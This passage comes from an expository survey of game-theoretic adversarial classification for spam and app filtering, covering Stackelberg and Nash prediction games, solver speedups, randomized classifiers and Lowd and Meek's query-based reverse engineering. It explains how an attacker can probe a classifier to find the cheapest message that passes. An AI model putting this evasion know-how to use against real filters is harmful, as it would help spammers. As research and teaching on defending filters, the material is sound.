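An ordinary learner overlooks the term $\lVert w\rVert^2$. The more heavily the learner relies on a feature, the more reason the attacker has to change it. Suppose $\tau$ stays at −0.2 and the learner doubles its weights to (4, 2) to flag the spam more firmly. The unaltered message now scores 6 instead of 3, but the attacker takes off 4 points instead of 1, so the altered message still scores 2. If the learner triples the weights, the altered message scores 0.

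The assumption of unlimited movement is a strong one for email. Brückner and Scheffer record only whether each word is present or absent. They transform these word lists into continuous features, but a finite set of word lists cannot fill a continuous space, so the attacker's formula can produce feature values that no message could have. The one-level problem also isn't convex, so standard software finds a solution that no small change would improve, but a much better one may exist elsewhere.

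### Three kinds of attacker

Brückner and Scheffer tried three attacker losses. One is the worst-case loss, $\ell_A = -\ell_L$, under which the attacker gains whatever the learner loses. This attacker wants spam delivered and legitimate mail blocked, so the model assumes that even legitimate senders want their own mail blocked. This loss isn't convex, and the one-level formula doesn't apply. They instead recast the attacker's penalty for manipulation as a fixed limit on how much each message can change, and trained the learner against the most damaging change within that limit.

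A support vector machine (SVM) looks for weights that separate two classes with a wide gap between them. Its hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1 - y\,(w\cdot x))$, penalizes any message whose score $w\cdot x$ isn't on the correct side of zero by at least 1. When the learner uses this loss against the worst-case attacker, the game reduces to the "SVM for invariances", an earlier method that trains on the most harmful permitted version of each example.

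The linear loss, $\ell_A = w\cdot\hat{x}$, describes a sender who wants every score as low as possible, whether the mail is spam or legitimate. Its slope is always 1, so $\tau_i$ equals $-n\,c^A_i/\rho_A$ whatever the score. If all messages matter equally to the sender, every score drops by the same amount, $\kappa = \lVert w\rVert^2/\rho_A$. A hinge-loss learner therefore requires unaltered spam to score at least $1+\kappa$ and unaltered legitimate mail to score at most $-(1-\kappa)$. In the example above, $\rho_A$ is 5 and $\kappa$ is 1, so spam must score 2 or more and legitimate mail 0 or less. As the manipulation penalty $\rho_A$ grows, $\kappa$ shrinks toward zero and the learner approaches an ordinary SVM.

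This classifier already existed as the "SVM with uneven margins", which its inventors had used to sort Chinese documents, a task with no attacker. An engineer could find the same filter by trying different margins on recent mail. The theory of the attacker explains why spam needs the larger margin, but it is not part of the finished filter, which contains only the weights.

The logistic loss, $\ell_A = \log(1 + e^{w\cdot\hat{x}})$, describes a sender who wants his mail delivered but gains little from lowering its score further once it passes the filter. The slope of the loss is 0.95 at a score of 3, 0.5 at 0, and 0.05 at −3. A sender whose mail scores well above zero therefore changes it almost as much as the linear attacker would, while one whose mail already passes easily barely changes it.

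Honest senders therefore mostly leave their mail unchanged, although the model does not distinguish them from spammers. Brückner and Scheffer checked this by counting the words that the predicted attacker changed. When the penalty for changing messages was low ($\rho_A = 4$), the attacker added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and deleted 17.6, but added only 1.4 to each legitimate message and deleted 1.6. When the penalty was higher ($\rho_A = 64$), the attacker added an average of 7.1 words to each spam message and deleted 8.7, and did not change legitimate mail.

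### The test on four email collections

Brückner and Scheffer tested the three versions on four collections of real email. The first came from an email service provider and held 169,612 messages from 2007 to 2010. The second held 128,117 messages from 1999 to 2006, taken from public mailing lists and a spam trap, an address that exists only to attract spam. The third held 108,178 messages from their own mail from 2005 to 2010. The fourth, TREC 2007, is a public benchmark of 75,496 messages from about three months of 2007.

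They set aside the 4,000 oldest messages in each collection for training and tested on the rest in date order. They trained every method 20 times, each time on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from those 4,000. They scored each method by the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked mail that is spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. They divided each collection's later mail into 20 successive portions and counted a win whenever one method did significantly better than another on a portion. This gave 80 comparisons for each pair of methods, and those without a significant difference counted as a win for neither.

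The table gives the wins and losses of the two strongest methods. The Nash version comes from an earlier game by Brückner and Scheffer, in which the two players choose at the same time.

| Opponent | Stackelberg with logistic loss | Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 69–6 | 72–0 |
| Logistic regression | 57–5 | 72–0 |
| SVM for invariances | 30–18 | 40–6 |
| Stackelberg with worst-case loss | 48–9 | 57–2 |
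| Stackelberg with linear loss | 23–10 | 33–17 |
| Each other | 16–14 | 14–16 |

Brückner and Scheffer emphasize that the logistic Stackelberg version won more often than it lost against every other method. But the table doesn't establish that committing first beats choosing simultaneously. The Stackelberg version beat the Nash version only 16 times to 14, and the two did not differ significantly in the other 50 comparisons. Against the remaining five methods, the Nash version had the better record in nearly every respect, and it never lost to a classifier that ignores the attacker.

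The 69 wins against the SVM also overstate what the attacker model contributed. All the Stackelberg versions in this test used a logistic loss for the learner, and logistic regression, which uses the same loss but no attacker model, beat the SVM 44 to 6. Logistic regression is the fairer comparison, and 57 to 5 against it is still a large margin.

The comparison with the worst-case version is the most informative test of whether a defense must model the attacker's goals. The worst-case version beat logistic regression 29 to 0, so expecting an attack helped even with a crude idea of what the attacker wants. The logistic version, whose attacker only wants his mail delivered, beat the worst-case version 48 to 9. Part of this gap may arise because the two versions limit the attacker's changes in different ways. The SVM for invariances, which also prepares for the worst case, lost to the logistic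 version by much less, 30 to 18.

Most methods performed about equally well on TREC 2007. Brückner and Scheffer attribute this to the short period the data covers, which gave spam little time to change. The advantage on the provider's mail also shrank as they increased the training set from 50 messages to 3,200, while the extra computing time that the game models needed grew.

No spammer in these collections had seen the filters being tested. The later spam came from people responding to the filters email providers were running at the time, or selling different things. The experiment therefore measures how well the predicted attacker's behavior matches several years of real change in spam. It doesn't show how the filters would perform against someone probing them directly.

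### A game with one data point

A version of the game with squared errors is simple enough to solve by hand. Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh (2020), in *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*, introduced it for learners that predict a number, such as a customer's medical costs, instead of a class. Each training example has features $x$, a true value $y$, and a target $z$, which is the prediction that the person supplying the data would like to get. That person, the attacker here, sees the weights and submits

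$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'}\; (w\cdot x' - z)^2 + \gamma\lVert x' - x\rVert^2$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the price of manipulation. The learner chooses $w$ to minimize the total of $(w\cdot\hat{x}_i - y_i)^2$.

Take a single data point with one feature, $x = 1$. The true value is $y = 1$, the attacker wants a prediction of $z = 0$, and $\gamma = 4$. Setting the slope of the attacker's cost to zero gives

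$$\hat{x} = \frac{\gamma x + wz}{\gamma + w^2} = \frac{4}{4 + w^2}$$

A naive learner, which expects honest data, picks $w = 1$ because 1 × 1 = 1. The attacker submits 4/5, and the learner predicts 0.8. A learner that anticipates the attacker picks $w = 2$. The attacker then submits 4/8, and the learner predicts 2 × 0.5 = 1. This prediction is correct even though the attacker has manipulated his data more than before.

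A still larger weight would be a mistake. At $w = 4$ the attacker submits 4/20, and the prediction falls back to 0.8. Bishop and colleagues explain this by rewriting the prediction as a weighted average:

$$w\cdot\hat{x} = \frac{w\cdot x + \alpha z}{1 + \alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\gamma}$$

The average combines the learner's prediction from honest data with the prediction the attacker wants. Larger weights let the attacker shift the prediction with smaller changes to the data, so they move the average toward his target. At $w = 2$, $\alpha$ is 1, so the prediction lies halfway between 2 and 0. At $w = 4$, $\alpha$ is 4 and the target counts for four fifths of the average.

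Now suppose the learner is wrong about the target, and the attacker really wants a prediction of 2. The learner has set $w = 2$ because it expected the attacker to push the prediction down. The honest value $x = 1$ already produces a prediction of 2, so the attacker gets the prediction he wants without changing the input. The naive learner, with $w = 1$, receives 1.2 and predicts 1.2. Its squared error is 0.04, compared with 1 for the learner that anticipated the wrong attacker. The best weight against this attacker is about 0.83, so the learner should have lowered its weight from the naive value instead of raising it.

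Bishop and colleagues measured the benefit when the learner anticipates the attacker correctly. They used records of 1,338 people's medical costs and simulated customers who alter their details to get a lower insurance quote. Some customers wanted their predicted costs to fall by $100, and others by $300. They compared anticipating these customers with using ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large weights and that they describe as optimal if the people supplying data are completely adversarial. With $\gamma$ above 0.4, anticipating the customers who wanted a $100 reduction made predictions at least $45 more accurate on average. With $\gamma$ above 0.5, anticipating those who wanted a $300 reduction made predictions at least $120 more accurate.

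These customers followed the formula exactly, and the learner knew their targets. The dollar figures therefore measure the gain with perfect information about the attacker, and a real insurer would gain less. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a verified training set that includes people's motivations, and that a learner often can't know these in advance.

Their method also beat the 2011 one at every value of $\gamma$ they tried. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (2020) complained that a line in the results, which the reviewer took to be the 2011 method, looked "suspiciously bad". The authors' reply settled that concern, but the reviewer remained unsure how significant the results were. Another reviewer thought the model was natural but likely to have only narrow uses.

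### Finding the best weights

The 2011 method can stop at a poor solution because the learner's error, as a function of the weights, may have several local minima. This is still true with squared errors, but the attacker's response then has an explicit formula, which several groups have used to find the global minimum with certainty. The general game remains NP-hard.

Bishop and colleagues guess a value for the total squared error, check whether any weights can achieve it, and use the result to halve the range of possible values. Each check requires solving a semidefinite program, a convex optimization over matrices in which any local optimum is also global. The procedure is reliable but slow. In the tests that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, it solved about 30 semidefinite programs for each problem.

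The 2021 paper treats the guessed error as an unknown, so a single semidefinite program finds it together with the weights. It then simplifies this to a second-order cone program, which is also convex. Each step of the usual algorithm then takes time proportional to the number of features instead of its cube. On a problem with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the time fell from 7,496 seconds to 0.37, so the paper reports a speedup of more than 20,000 times. The 0.37 seconds excludes a preparatory matrix decomposition that took another 0.41. With that included, the speedup is about 9,700 times.

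The decomposition became the bottleneck for larger problems. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, eliminated it by a change of variables:

$$\tilde{w} = \frac{2w}{\sqrt{\gamma}\,(1+\alpha)}, \qquad \tilde{\alpha} = \frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha + 1}$$

Because $\alpha$ equals $\lVert w\rVert^2/\gamma$, the new variables always satisfy $\lVert\tilde{w}\rVert^2 + \tilde{\alpha}^2 = 1$. Every choice of weights becomes a point on a sphere. The fraction in the learner's error disappears, and what remains is an ordinary least-squares problem on that sphere:

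$$\min_{\tilde{w},\,\tilde{\alpha}}\; \Big\lVert \frac{\sqrt{\gamma}}{2}X\tilde{w} + \frac{\tilde{\alpha}}{2}z - \Big(y - \frac{z}{2}\Big)\Big\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\tilde{w}\rVert^2 + \tilde{\alpha}^2 = 1$$

where the rows of $X$ are the examples' features and $y$ and $z$ now list their true values and targets.

With the one data point from before, the sphere is a circle. The naive weight $w = 1$ becomes the point (0.8, −0.6), $w = 2$ becomes (1, 0), and $w = 4$ becomes (0.8, 0.6). In this example, the first coordinate equals the learner's prediction, so the best weight, $w = 2$, is the rightmost point on the circle. The points for $w = 1$ and $w = 4$ are mirror images, and both weights predict 0.8.

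A sphere is not a convex set, but this type of problem is well studied, and fast algorithms can find its global minimum. Their running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the data, which helps with text because most messages contain only a tiny fraction of the vocabulary.

Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, kept the sphere and built a simpler solver for it. The solver alternates between solving the least-squares problem without the sphere constraint and moving the answer to the nearest point on the sphere. It carries a correction from each round to the next so that the results of the two steps gradually agree. The least-squares step uses the same matrix in every round, so the solver factors that matrix once and reuses the result. The table compares each advance with the method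 before it. The groups used different computers and data, so the times are comparable only within a row.

| Advance | Examples × features | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone program (Wang and colleagues, 2021) | 1,000 × 2,000 | 7,496 s | 0.37 s, plus 0.41 s of preparation |
| Sphere (Wang and colleagues, 2022) | 15,000 × 30,000, 1% nonzero | 1,539 s | 2.4 s |
| Alternating solver (Wei and colleagues, 2026) | 15,000 × 30,000, 0.01% nonzero | 1.35 s | 0.68 s |

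On the problem in the last row, the cone program took 342 seconds, about 500 times as long as the alternating solver. But the new solver isn't always the fastest. With 90,000 examples and the same number of features, it took 9.0 seconds, while an algorithm from the 2022 paper took 2.8 seconds.

The proof that the solver finds the global optimum has a gap. Wei and colleagues argue that any point where the solver settles satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, but they wrongly claim that on a sphere these conditions guarantee the best answer. In the one-point example, the point (−1, 0) also satisfies the conditions, yet it corresponds to $w = -2$, which predicts −1 when the true value is 1 and is the worst choice on the circle. The tests are more reassuring, since the solver's total error agreed with that of the cone program to within 0.01 percent on all the real data sets they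 report.

### Attackers without a formula

These fast methods work only for linear predictors and squared errors. For other games, a learner can simulate the attacker instead of solving for his response. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) simulates an attacker who improves his attack in many small steps, then calculates how a slight change in the learner's weights would have altered the final attack. The learner adjusts its weights accordingly and repeats. One version of the method stores every step of the attack, which is fast but uses a lot of memory. The other stores almost nothing, but its running time grows with the number of variables the attacker controls.

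Naveiro and Ríos Insua tried the fast version on 4,898 white wines, with a producer who tampers with a rival's quality measurements to get the rival's wines rated zero. As tampering became easier, ordinary ridge regression's error rose, while the adversary-aware learner's error hardly changed. Training took about 132 seconds. The learner again knew the attacker's target and costs, an assumption they call common knowledge. Their method also requires the attacker to have only one best response to each classifier.

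*Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) drops this last requirement, along with the convex loss and unlimited feature space of the 2011 model. Its attacker chooses a probability distribution over words and generates new messages from it, rather than being penalised for altering existing ones. This keeps the model in the original feature space, where each word is either present or absent. Quite different distributions may evade a filter equally well, so ties matter again, and the learner prepares for the most harmful of the tied distributions. Benfield and colleagues report significantly better predictions than the 2011 model on later spam and fake reviews. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) applies a newer algorithm to a pessimistic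 spam game of this kind, on four collections including Ling-Spam, which Dalvi and colleagues used in 2004.

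## Who moves first, and whether to randomize

The Stackelberg prediction game assumes that the attacker sees the filter before he writes his mail. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) consider this assumption pessimistic, because email providers and credit card companies don't publish full descriptions of their defenses. Their game uses cost functions of the same form, but the learner and the attacker choose at the same time, so each has to predict the other's choice.

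### Choosing at the same time

If the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and both players are rational and know each other's costs, each can work out the equilibrium and expect the other to play it. If there are several, the players may aim at different ones.

An invented example with a single message illustrates the danger. The message has one feature, which starts at 0, and its score is that feature multiplied by the learner's weight. Because the message is legitimate, the sender and the learner both want a low score. Both have a logistic loss, and both penalties, $\rho_L$ and $\rho_A$, are 0.1. In one equilibrium, the learner sets the weight to 1.48 and the sender moves the feature to −1.48. In another, both signs are reversed. In both equilibria, the score is about −2.2, the message gets through, and each player's total loss, including the penalty, is about 0.2. But if the learner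 uses the weight from the first equilibrium and the sender uses the feature value from the second, the score is about +2.2. The filter then blocks a message that both players wanted delivered, and each player's total loss rises to about 2.4. Brückner and colleagues warn that the losses from such mismatches can be arbitrarily large.

They prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the penalties are smooth and strongly convex, and each player chooses from a bounded convex set. For the equilibrium to be unique, they add three conditions. The two players' losses must have the same curvature at every score. The cost of altering one message must not depend on how the attacker alters the others, unless both players give each message the same weight. Finally, the penalties must be large enough. With logistic losses and equally important messages, this last condition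 is

$$\rho_L\,\rho_A \ge 1$$

The easier it is for the attacker to change his mail, the more strongly the learner must penalize large weights. In the one-message example, the product is only 0.01.

These conditions replace an earlier set. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, had published a uniqueness theorem, but Kanzow found a flaw in its proof. The proof showed that two matrices each had only eigenvalues with positive real parts, and inferred that their sum did too. This doesn't follow. For example,

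$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 10\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 10 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 10\\ 10 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices on the left have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but the sum has an eigenvalue of −8.

The new conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Brückner and colleagues ran two algorithms on real email from random starting points. Both always reached the same equilibrium when the penalties satisfied the condition, and they still did when the product of the penalties was as low as a quarter of the required value. Below that, some runs failed to converge or headed for different equilibria. Similarly, the one-message example has extra equilibria only when the product is below one quarter.

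The spam tests used the same four email collections as the Stackelberg experiments. One test measured how much performance a learner loses by preparing for an attack that doesn't happen. It compared ordinary logistic regression with the Nash version, first on unaltered mail and then on mail that a simulated attacker had altered using its equilibrium strategy. The table gives F-measures, where higher is better.

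| Collection | Ordinary, no attack | Nash, no attack | Ordinary, attack | Nash, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's mail | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Authors' own mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the Nash filter loses 0.033 if there is no attack and gains 0.013 if there is one, so it is worth using only if attacks occur more than about 70 percent of the time. On the mailing lists, it loses 0.003 and gains 0.018, so even a small chance of attack justifies using it. The comparison probably understates the gain, because the simulated attacker did not choose the best response to the ordinary filter.

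On real mail from later years, the Nash version of the support vector machine beat logistic regression in 71 comparisons and lost 2, and it beat the worst-case method, the SVM for invariances, in 57 and lost 3. Training took up to 150 times as long as for the ordinary methods. The learner also had to guess the attacker's penalty $\rho_A$. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it from the most recent training mail, but changing it had almost no effect on performance on that mail, although it did affect performance on later mail.

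### Speed and the order of play

Simultaneous play requires that the attacker know nothing about the particular filter he faces. Brückner and Scheffer point out that a spammer who can probe the filter violates this condition, and that the learner's equilibrium strategy is then not guaranteed to be a good one. This is partly why they have the learner move first.

Other models make the attacker the leader. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues start with an attacker who changes his behavior to escape the current classifier and a learner who then updates it. Liu and Chawla (2010), in *Mining Adversarial Patterns via Regularized Loss Minimization*, also use a Stackelberg game led by the attacker, and report that the resulting classifiers are more robust to further changes in the data. Brückner and Scheffer object that an attacker who leads would have to reveal how future mail will differ from past mail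 before the learner chose its filter, which would leave the learner with only an ordinary training problem.

A spammer reveals his move when he sends the mail. Whether this helps the learner depends on how long the campaign continues after the learner retrains. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) that the relative speed at which the two sides adapt determines who leads. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find their best response to it, and the learner leads. If the learner retrains every few hours and spammers change their mail once a week, most of each week's mail will meet a filter already trained on that week's mail. A spammer who understands this will choose the mail that produces the filter most favorable to him, which makes him the leader.

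Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of a similar tactic among ride-sharing drivers, who logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would detect a shortage and raise fares, then logged back on.

The formal result covers the two extremes. Play converges to the equilibrium in which the learner leads if the learner updates much more slowly than the people it classifies, and to the one in which they lead if it updates much faster. The proof assumes that these people learn from experience and eventually do about as well, on average, as they would have with the best fixed choice in hindsight. It also assumes that the learner can tell how fast they adapt. A spam filter can retrain quickly only if someone labels the new mail just as quickly.

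With optimal play, leading is never worse than moving simultaneously, but it can be worse than following. Zrnic and colleagues analyze a linear regression in which people shift their features to raise their predicted score. Suppose the true weights have length 1 and people can shift their features by up to 2. If the learner leads, it shrinks its weights to prepare for the full shift. Its squared error, apart from unavoidable noise, is 0.8, and the shift raises people's scores by 0.4.

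If the people lead, a shift of size $m$ raises their scores by

$$\frac{m}{1+m^2}$$

because the learner relies less on the features the more people shift them. The gain is greatest at $m = 1$, so people stop there, although they could go further. Their scores then rise by 0.5 and the learner's error falls to 0.5, so both sides do better. If people can't shift their features by more than 1 in the first place, the order of play makes no difference.

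This example depends on the learner being unable to add a constant to its predictions. If it could, it would subtract the shared shift no matter which side led. But Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression when only one class manipulates its features, as in spam. Neither side does worse if the manipulators lead, and in simulations both often did better. The advantage disappeared when manipulation was tightly limited or heavily penalized.

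The right order of play depends on the application, specifically on how much attackers can learn by probing, how long a filter stays in use, and how quickly each side adapts. Brückner and colleagues also say that whether their simultaneous game is appropriate depends on the application. The tests on the spam collections did not settle which order is right for email.

### When the defender need not know

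In some games, a defender can choose well without knowing whether the attacker is watching. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) studies games in which an attacker picks one target and a defender has too few guards to protect them all. If the attacker picks a guarded target, he always does worse, and the defender better, than if it were unguarded. Police at Los Angeles International Airport used a system based on such games to place checkpoints and assign dog patrols.

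Suppose one guard has to protect two terminals. An attacker gains 2 from attacking terminal A and 1 from attacking terminal B, but nothing if the guard is there. If the guard is at A two thirds of the time and at B the rest, the attacker expects to gain 2/3 at either terminal. Any other split would raise the attacker's expected gain at one of them.

Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff in this way. The equilibria are also interchangeable. If there are several, each player can take a strategy from a different one and the pair is still an equilibrium, so the mismatch in the one-message example can't happen in these games. If any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just part of it, the defender's optimal Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, and the defender can play it whether or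 not the attacker observes it.

This means the defender doesn't have to find out what the attacker sees, but still has to learn what he wants. The guard's two-thirds share depends only on the attacker's gains at the two terminals.

The result can fail when there are constraints on how the defender assigns resources. Air marshals, for example, have to fly complete round trips, so they can't cover one flight and skip the return. In simulations, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the Stackelberg strategy was still a Nash strategy in nearly all games with such constraints, but often not when the attacker could hit several targets at once. This seriously limits how well the result applies to spam filtering, because spammers send many messages to many people. Blocking legitimate mail also does harm, whereas a security game has no penalty for guarding a target that nobody attacks.

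The reviewer game in the first section isn't a security game either, because adding reviewers lowers the learner's payoff even on a day with disguised spam. In that game, the learner can get nearly 2.5 by committing to a visible schedule but only 1 if both players choose at the same time, so its payoff depends heavily on whether the attacker can see the schedule.

### Why a fixed rule can be exploited

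The airport guard and the part-time reviewers rely on chance, and a classifier can too. Suppose a filter has time to check only the links or only the attachments in each message, and a spammer can put his offer in either place. If the filter always checks links, he uses attachments and all his spam gets through. If the filter tosses a coin for each message, about half gets through wherever he puts the offer, even if he knows about the coin. But if he could see the result of each toss before sending, all his spam would get through again.

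The benefit of randomizing therefore depends on whether the attacker sees only the probabilities or also the rule the learner has drawn. A filter that tosses the coin once a week is hardly better than a fixed one, because a few test messages will reveal that week's rule. Tossing for each message avoids this problem, but a spammer can then send the same message twice, with a three-in-four chance that at least one copy gets through.

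Randomness is more graded in the game that Dritsoula and colleagues solved. The two players choose simultaneously, so the attacker can anticipate the defender's probabilities but not which classifier the defender draws. The attacker keeps the reward of his attack even if he is detected. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption doesn't fit ordinary spam filtering, because a blocked message earns nothing. It fits malicious apps better, since an app may collect money or personal data for some time before the store removes it.

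Suppose an app can behave at level 1, 2 or 3, which would earn a malicious developer 1, 2 or 3. Detection subtracts 4 from his payoff. There are four honest apps for every malicious one, and 70, 20 and 10 percent of the honest apps behave at levels 1, 2 and 3. The store loses 2 for each honest app it flags, plus whatever the malicious developer gains. The table shows how he would respond to three fixed rules and a random one, which flags nothing half the time, only level 3 a quarter of the time, and levels 2 and 3 the remaining quarter.

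| Store's rule | Attacker's best response | Attacker's payoff | Store's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | Level 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Flag level 3 | Level 2 | 2 | −2.8 |
| Flag levels 2 and 3 | Level 1 | 1 | −3.4 |
| Random mix | Any level | 1 | −1.8 |

Against a fixed rule, the attacker chooses the most rewarding behavior that the store doesn't flag. Under the random rule, the store detects level 2 a quarter of the time and level 3 half the time. The higher risk cancels the higher reward, so he gets 1 whatever he does. The store gets −1.8, which is better than under any fixed rule, even if the attacker learns its probabilities.

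In equilibrium, the attacker randomizes too, using levels 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent. Like honest developers, he uses level 2 twice as often as level 3. If he used level 3 more often, the store would gain by always flagging it. Dritsoula and colleagues show that, in general, the attacker concentrates on the most rewarding behaviors and, wherever detection is possible but not certain, imitates the relative frequencies of normal users.

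Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, begin with an objective that leaves out the attacker's rewards and penalties. Their learner has two classifiers and picks one at random for each input. The attacker sees the labels this random policy gave to many past inputs, but doesn't know which classifier will label his next one. He looks for the single classifier that best imitates the policy. The learner's objective is to make this imitation inaccurate without making too many errors itself.

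For example, suppose one filter errs on 5 percent of mail, the other errs on 3 percent, and they disagree on 6 percent. The learner uses the worse filter for a share $p$ of messages, where $p$ is at most one half. The attacker's best imitation is a copy of the better filter, which mispredicts the learner's policy on $6p$ percent of messages. The learner's own error is $3 + 2p$ percent. Both errors increase linearly with $p$, so the learner does best either by using only the better filter or by tossing a fair coin to choose between the two, unless the benefit of the attacker's added error exactly offsets the harm of the learner's own.

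Vorobeychik and Li found much the same pattern when they modeled the attacks themselves. The learner should choose between the two classifiers with equal probability when attacks are highly targeted, even if one is less accurate, but should usually use only the better one when attacks are indiscriminate. In an experiment on Enron email, they trained two filters on separate sets of features and chose between them at random. This made the policy harder to imitate, but the benefit faded with more training data because the two filters became more alike.

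### Announcing the draw

Secrecy can hurt a learner if some of the people who adapt deserve to be accepted. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies a learner that classifies people one at a time, drawing a new classifier at random for each. In one version of the problem, each person knows only the probabilities, while in the other the learner announces the classifier before the person responds. Earlier work had shown that announcing it is strictly better for the learner. The learner's regret (its excess errors over the best fixed rule) may grow in proportion to the number of people if it keeps the draw secret, but can grow more slowly if it announces the draw.

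A made-up case suggests why. A lender doesn't know which of ten certificates best identifies reliable borrowers, so for each applicant it picks one at random and accepts only someone who holds it. A reliable applicant could obtain any of the ten. If the lender announces its pick, she gets that certificate and the lender correctly accepts her. If it announces only the probabilities, she has to guess which one to get, and if all ten are equally likely, the lender wrongly rejects her nine times in ten. The spammer who doesn't know whether the filter will check links or attachments also has to guess, but his wrong guesses help the learner.

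Announcing the classifier also helps the learner collect data. Hutton and colleagues have the learner occasionally announce that it will accept everyone. Nobody then has a reason to alter their features, so the learner sees the true ones and can discard the rules that would have misclassified those people. The rest of the time, it picks at random from the remaining rules. If one of $n$ candidate rules is perfect, the expected number of mistakes over $T$ people grows no faster than $\sqrt{T\log n}$. This improves on the known guarantees for learners that don't randomize, but only when $T$ is fairly small. Over long sequences, randomizing can't beat the lower bound on mistakes that earlier work proved for learners that don't randomize.

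When no rule is perfect, another of their algorithms guarantees regret of at most order $\sqrt{T\log n}$. The best earlier guarantee of this kind grew roughly as $T^{3/4}$. Having 16 times as many people multiplies the new bound by 4 and the old one by about 8. The new rate matches the best possible rate when people don't manipulate their features. To achieve it, the learner must sometimes use rules outside the original $n$, such as accepting everyone.

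These guarantees require the learner to know which changes each person can make. The learner doesn't need a separate estimate of how much each person values acceptance, but the list of possible changes may already depend on such an estimate, as it would in the model of Hardt and colleagues.

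## Reverse engineering a classifier through its answers

A spammer who can't read a provider's filter can still send messages to his own account and see which ones arrive. Each test is a membership query, an input submitted to a classifier to see which label it returns. Dalvi and colleagues had assumed that the attacker knows everything about the filter. In 2005, Lowd and Meek asked how many queries an attacker needs without that knowledge.

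### The cheapest input that passes

The attacker in this problem has an ideal input $x^a$, such as the spam message that sells best, but the classifier flags it. A cost function $a(x)$ gives the manipulation cost of submitting $x$ instead. He also has one example of an input that the classifier flags and one that it passes. If $c(x)$ is 1 for flagged inputs and 0 for the rest, the lowest cost at which he can get through is

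$$\text{MAC}(c,a) = \min_{x:\,c(x)=0} a(x)$$

which Lowd and Meek call the minimal adversarial cost. They call a set of classifiers "ACRE learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some algorithm always finds an input with this cost using polynomially many queries. That means the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the lengths of the descriptions of the classifier and the two examples. If the algorithm guarantees only a cost of at most $k$ times the minimum, the classifiers are ACRE $k$-learnable.

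In learning theory, the goal is usually a copy that agrees with the original classifier on most inputs from some distribution. The attacker needs only one good input and can be wrong about all the others, yet his task can be much harder. Lowd and Meek describe a filter with $n$ yes-or-no features that passes only two messages. A copy that flags everything is wrong about just two of the $2^n$ possible messages. But an attacker who starts with the message that suits him less can find the better one only by a lucky guess or an exponentially long search.

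The difficulty also depends on what the attacker wants. If he values all passing inputs equally, he needs no queries, because he already has an input that passes.

### Linear classifiers

Lowd and Meek paired linear classifiers, which include naive Bayes filters, with linear costs, in which each feature has a price per unit of change:

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\lvert x_i - x^a_i\rvert$$

If the features are continuous, the attacker needs to change only one of them. Suppose his ideal input scores 6 above the threshold. One feature has weight 3 and a penalty of 1 per unit of change, and another has weight 4 and a penalty of 2. He can reach the threshold by changing the first by 2 units, for a penalty of 2, or the second by 1.5 units, for a penalty of 3. Any mixture of the two gives a penalty somewhere in between, so he should change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to penalty.

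To find that feature, the algorithm estimates the weights. It starts with the flagged example and changes one feature at a time to match the passing example. At some point the label flips, which proves that the last feature changed has a nonzero weight. The algorithm then searches along that feature, halving the range with each query, until it reaches a point almost exactly on the boundary. From there it moves one unit along the same feature and measures how far each other feature must move to cross the boundary again. If another feature must move only half a unit, it has twice the weight of the first.

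Twenty halvings measure a distance to about one part in a million, so high precision takes few extra queries. The attacker still doesn't know the weights exactly, so he may pick a feature that is not quite the best. Lowd and Meek prove that he can get within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum cost, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, with polynomially many queries.

This method fails for a spam filter that records only whether each word is present, because a word's value can't change by a fraction. Even finding out whether a word can ever change a label can be hard. Suppose three words have weights 3, 5 and 9, and a fourth has weight 0.5. If the threshold is 12, a message with the words weighing 3 and 9 scores exactly 12 and passes, and adding the fourth word gets it flagged. If the threshold is 11, no combination of the first three adds up to 11, and the fourth word never changes a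 label. With hundreds of words, there are far too many combinations to check. Lowd and Meek prove that the problem is NP-complete, like the knapsack problem, even for someone who knows all the weights.

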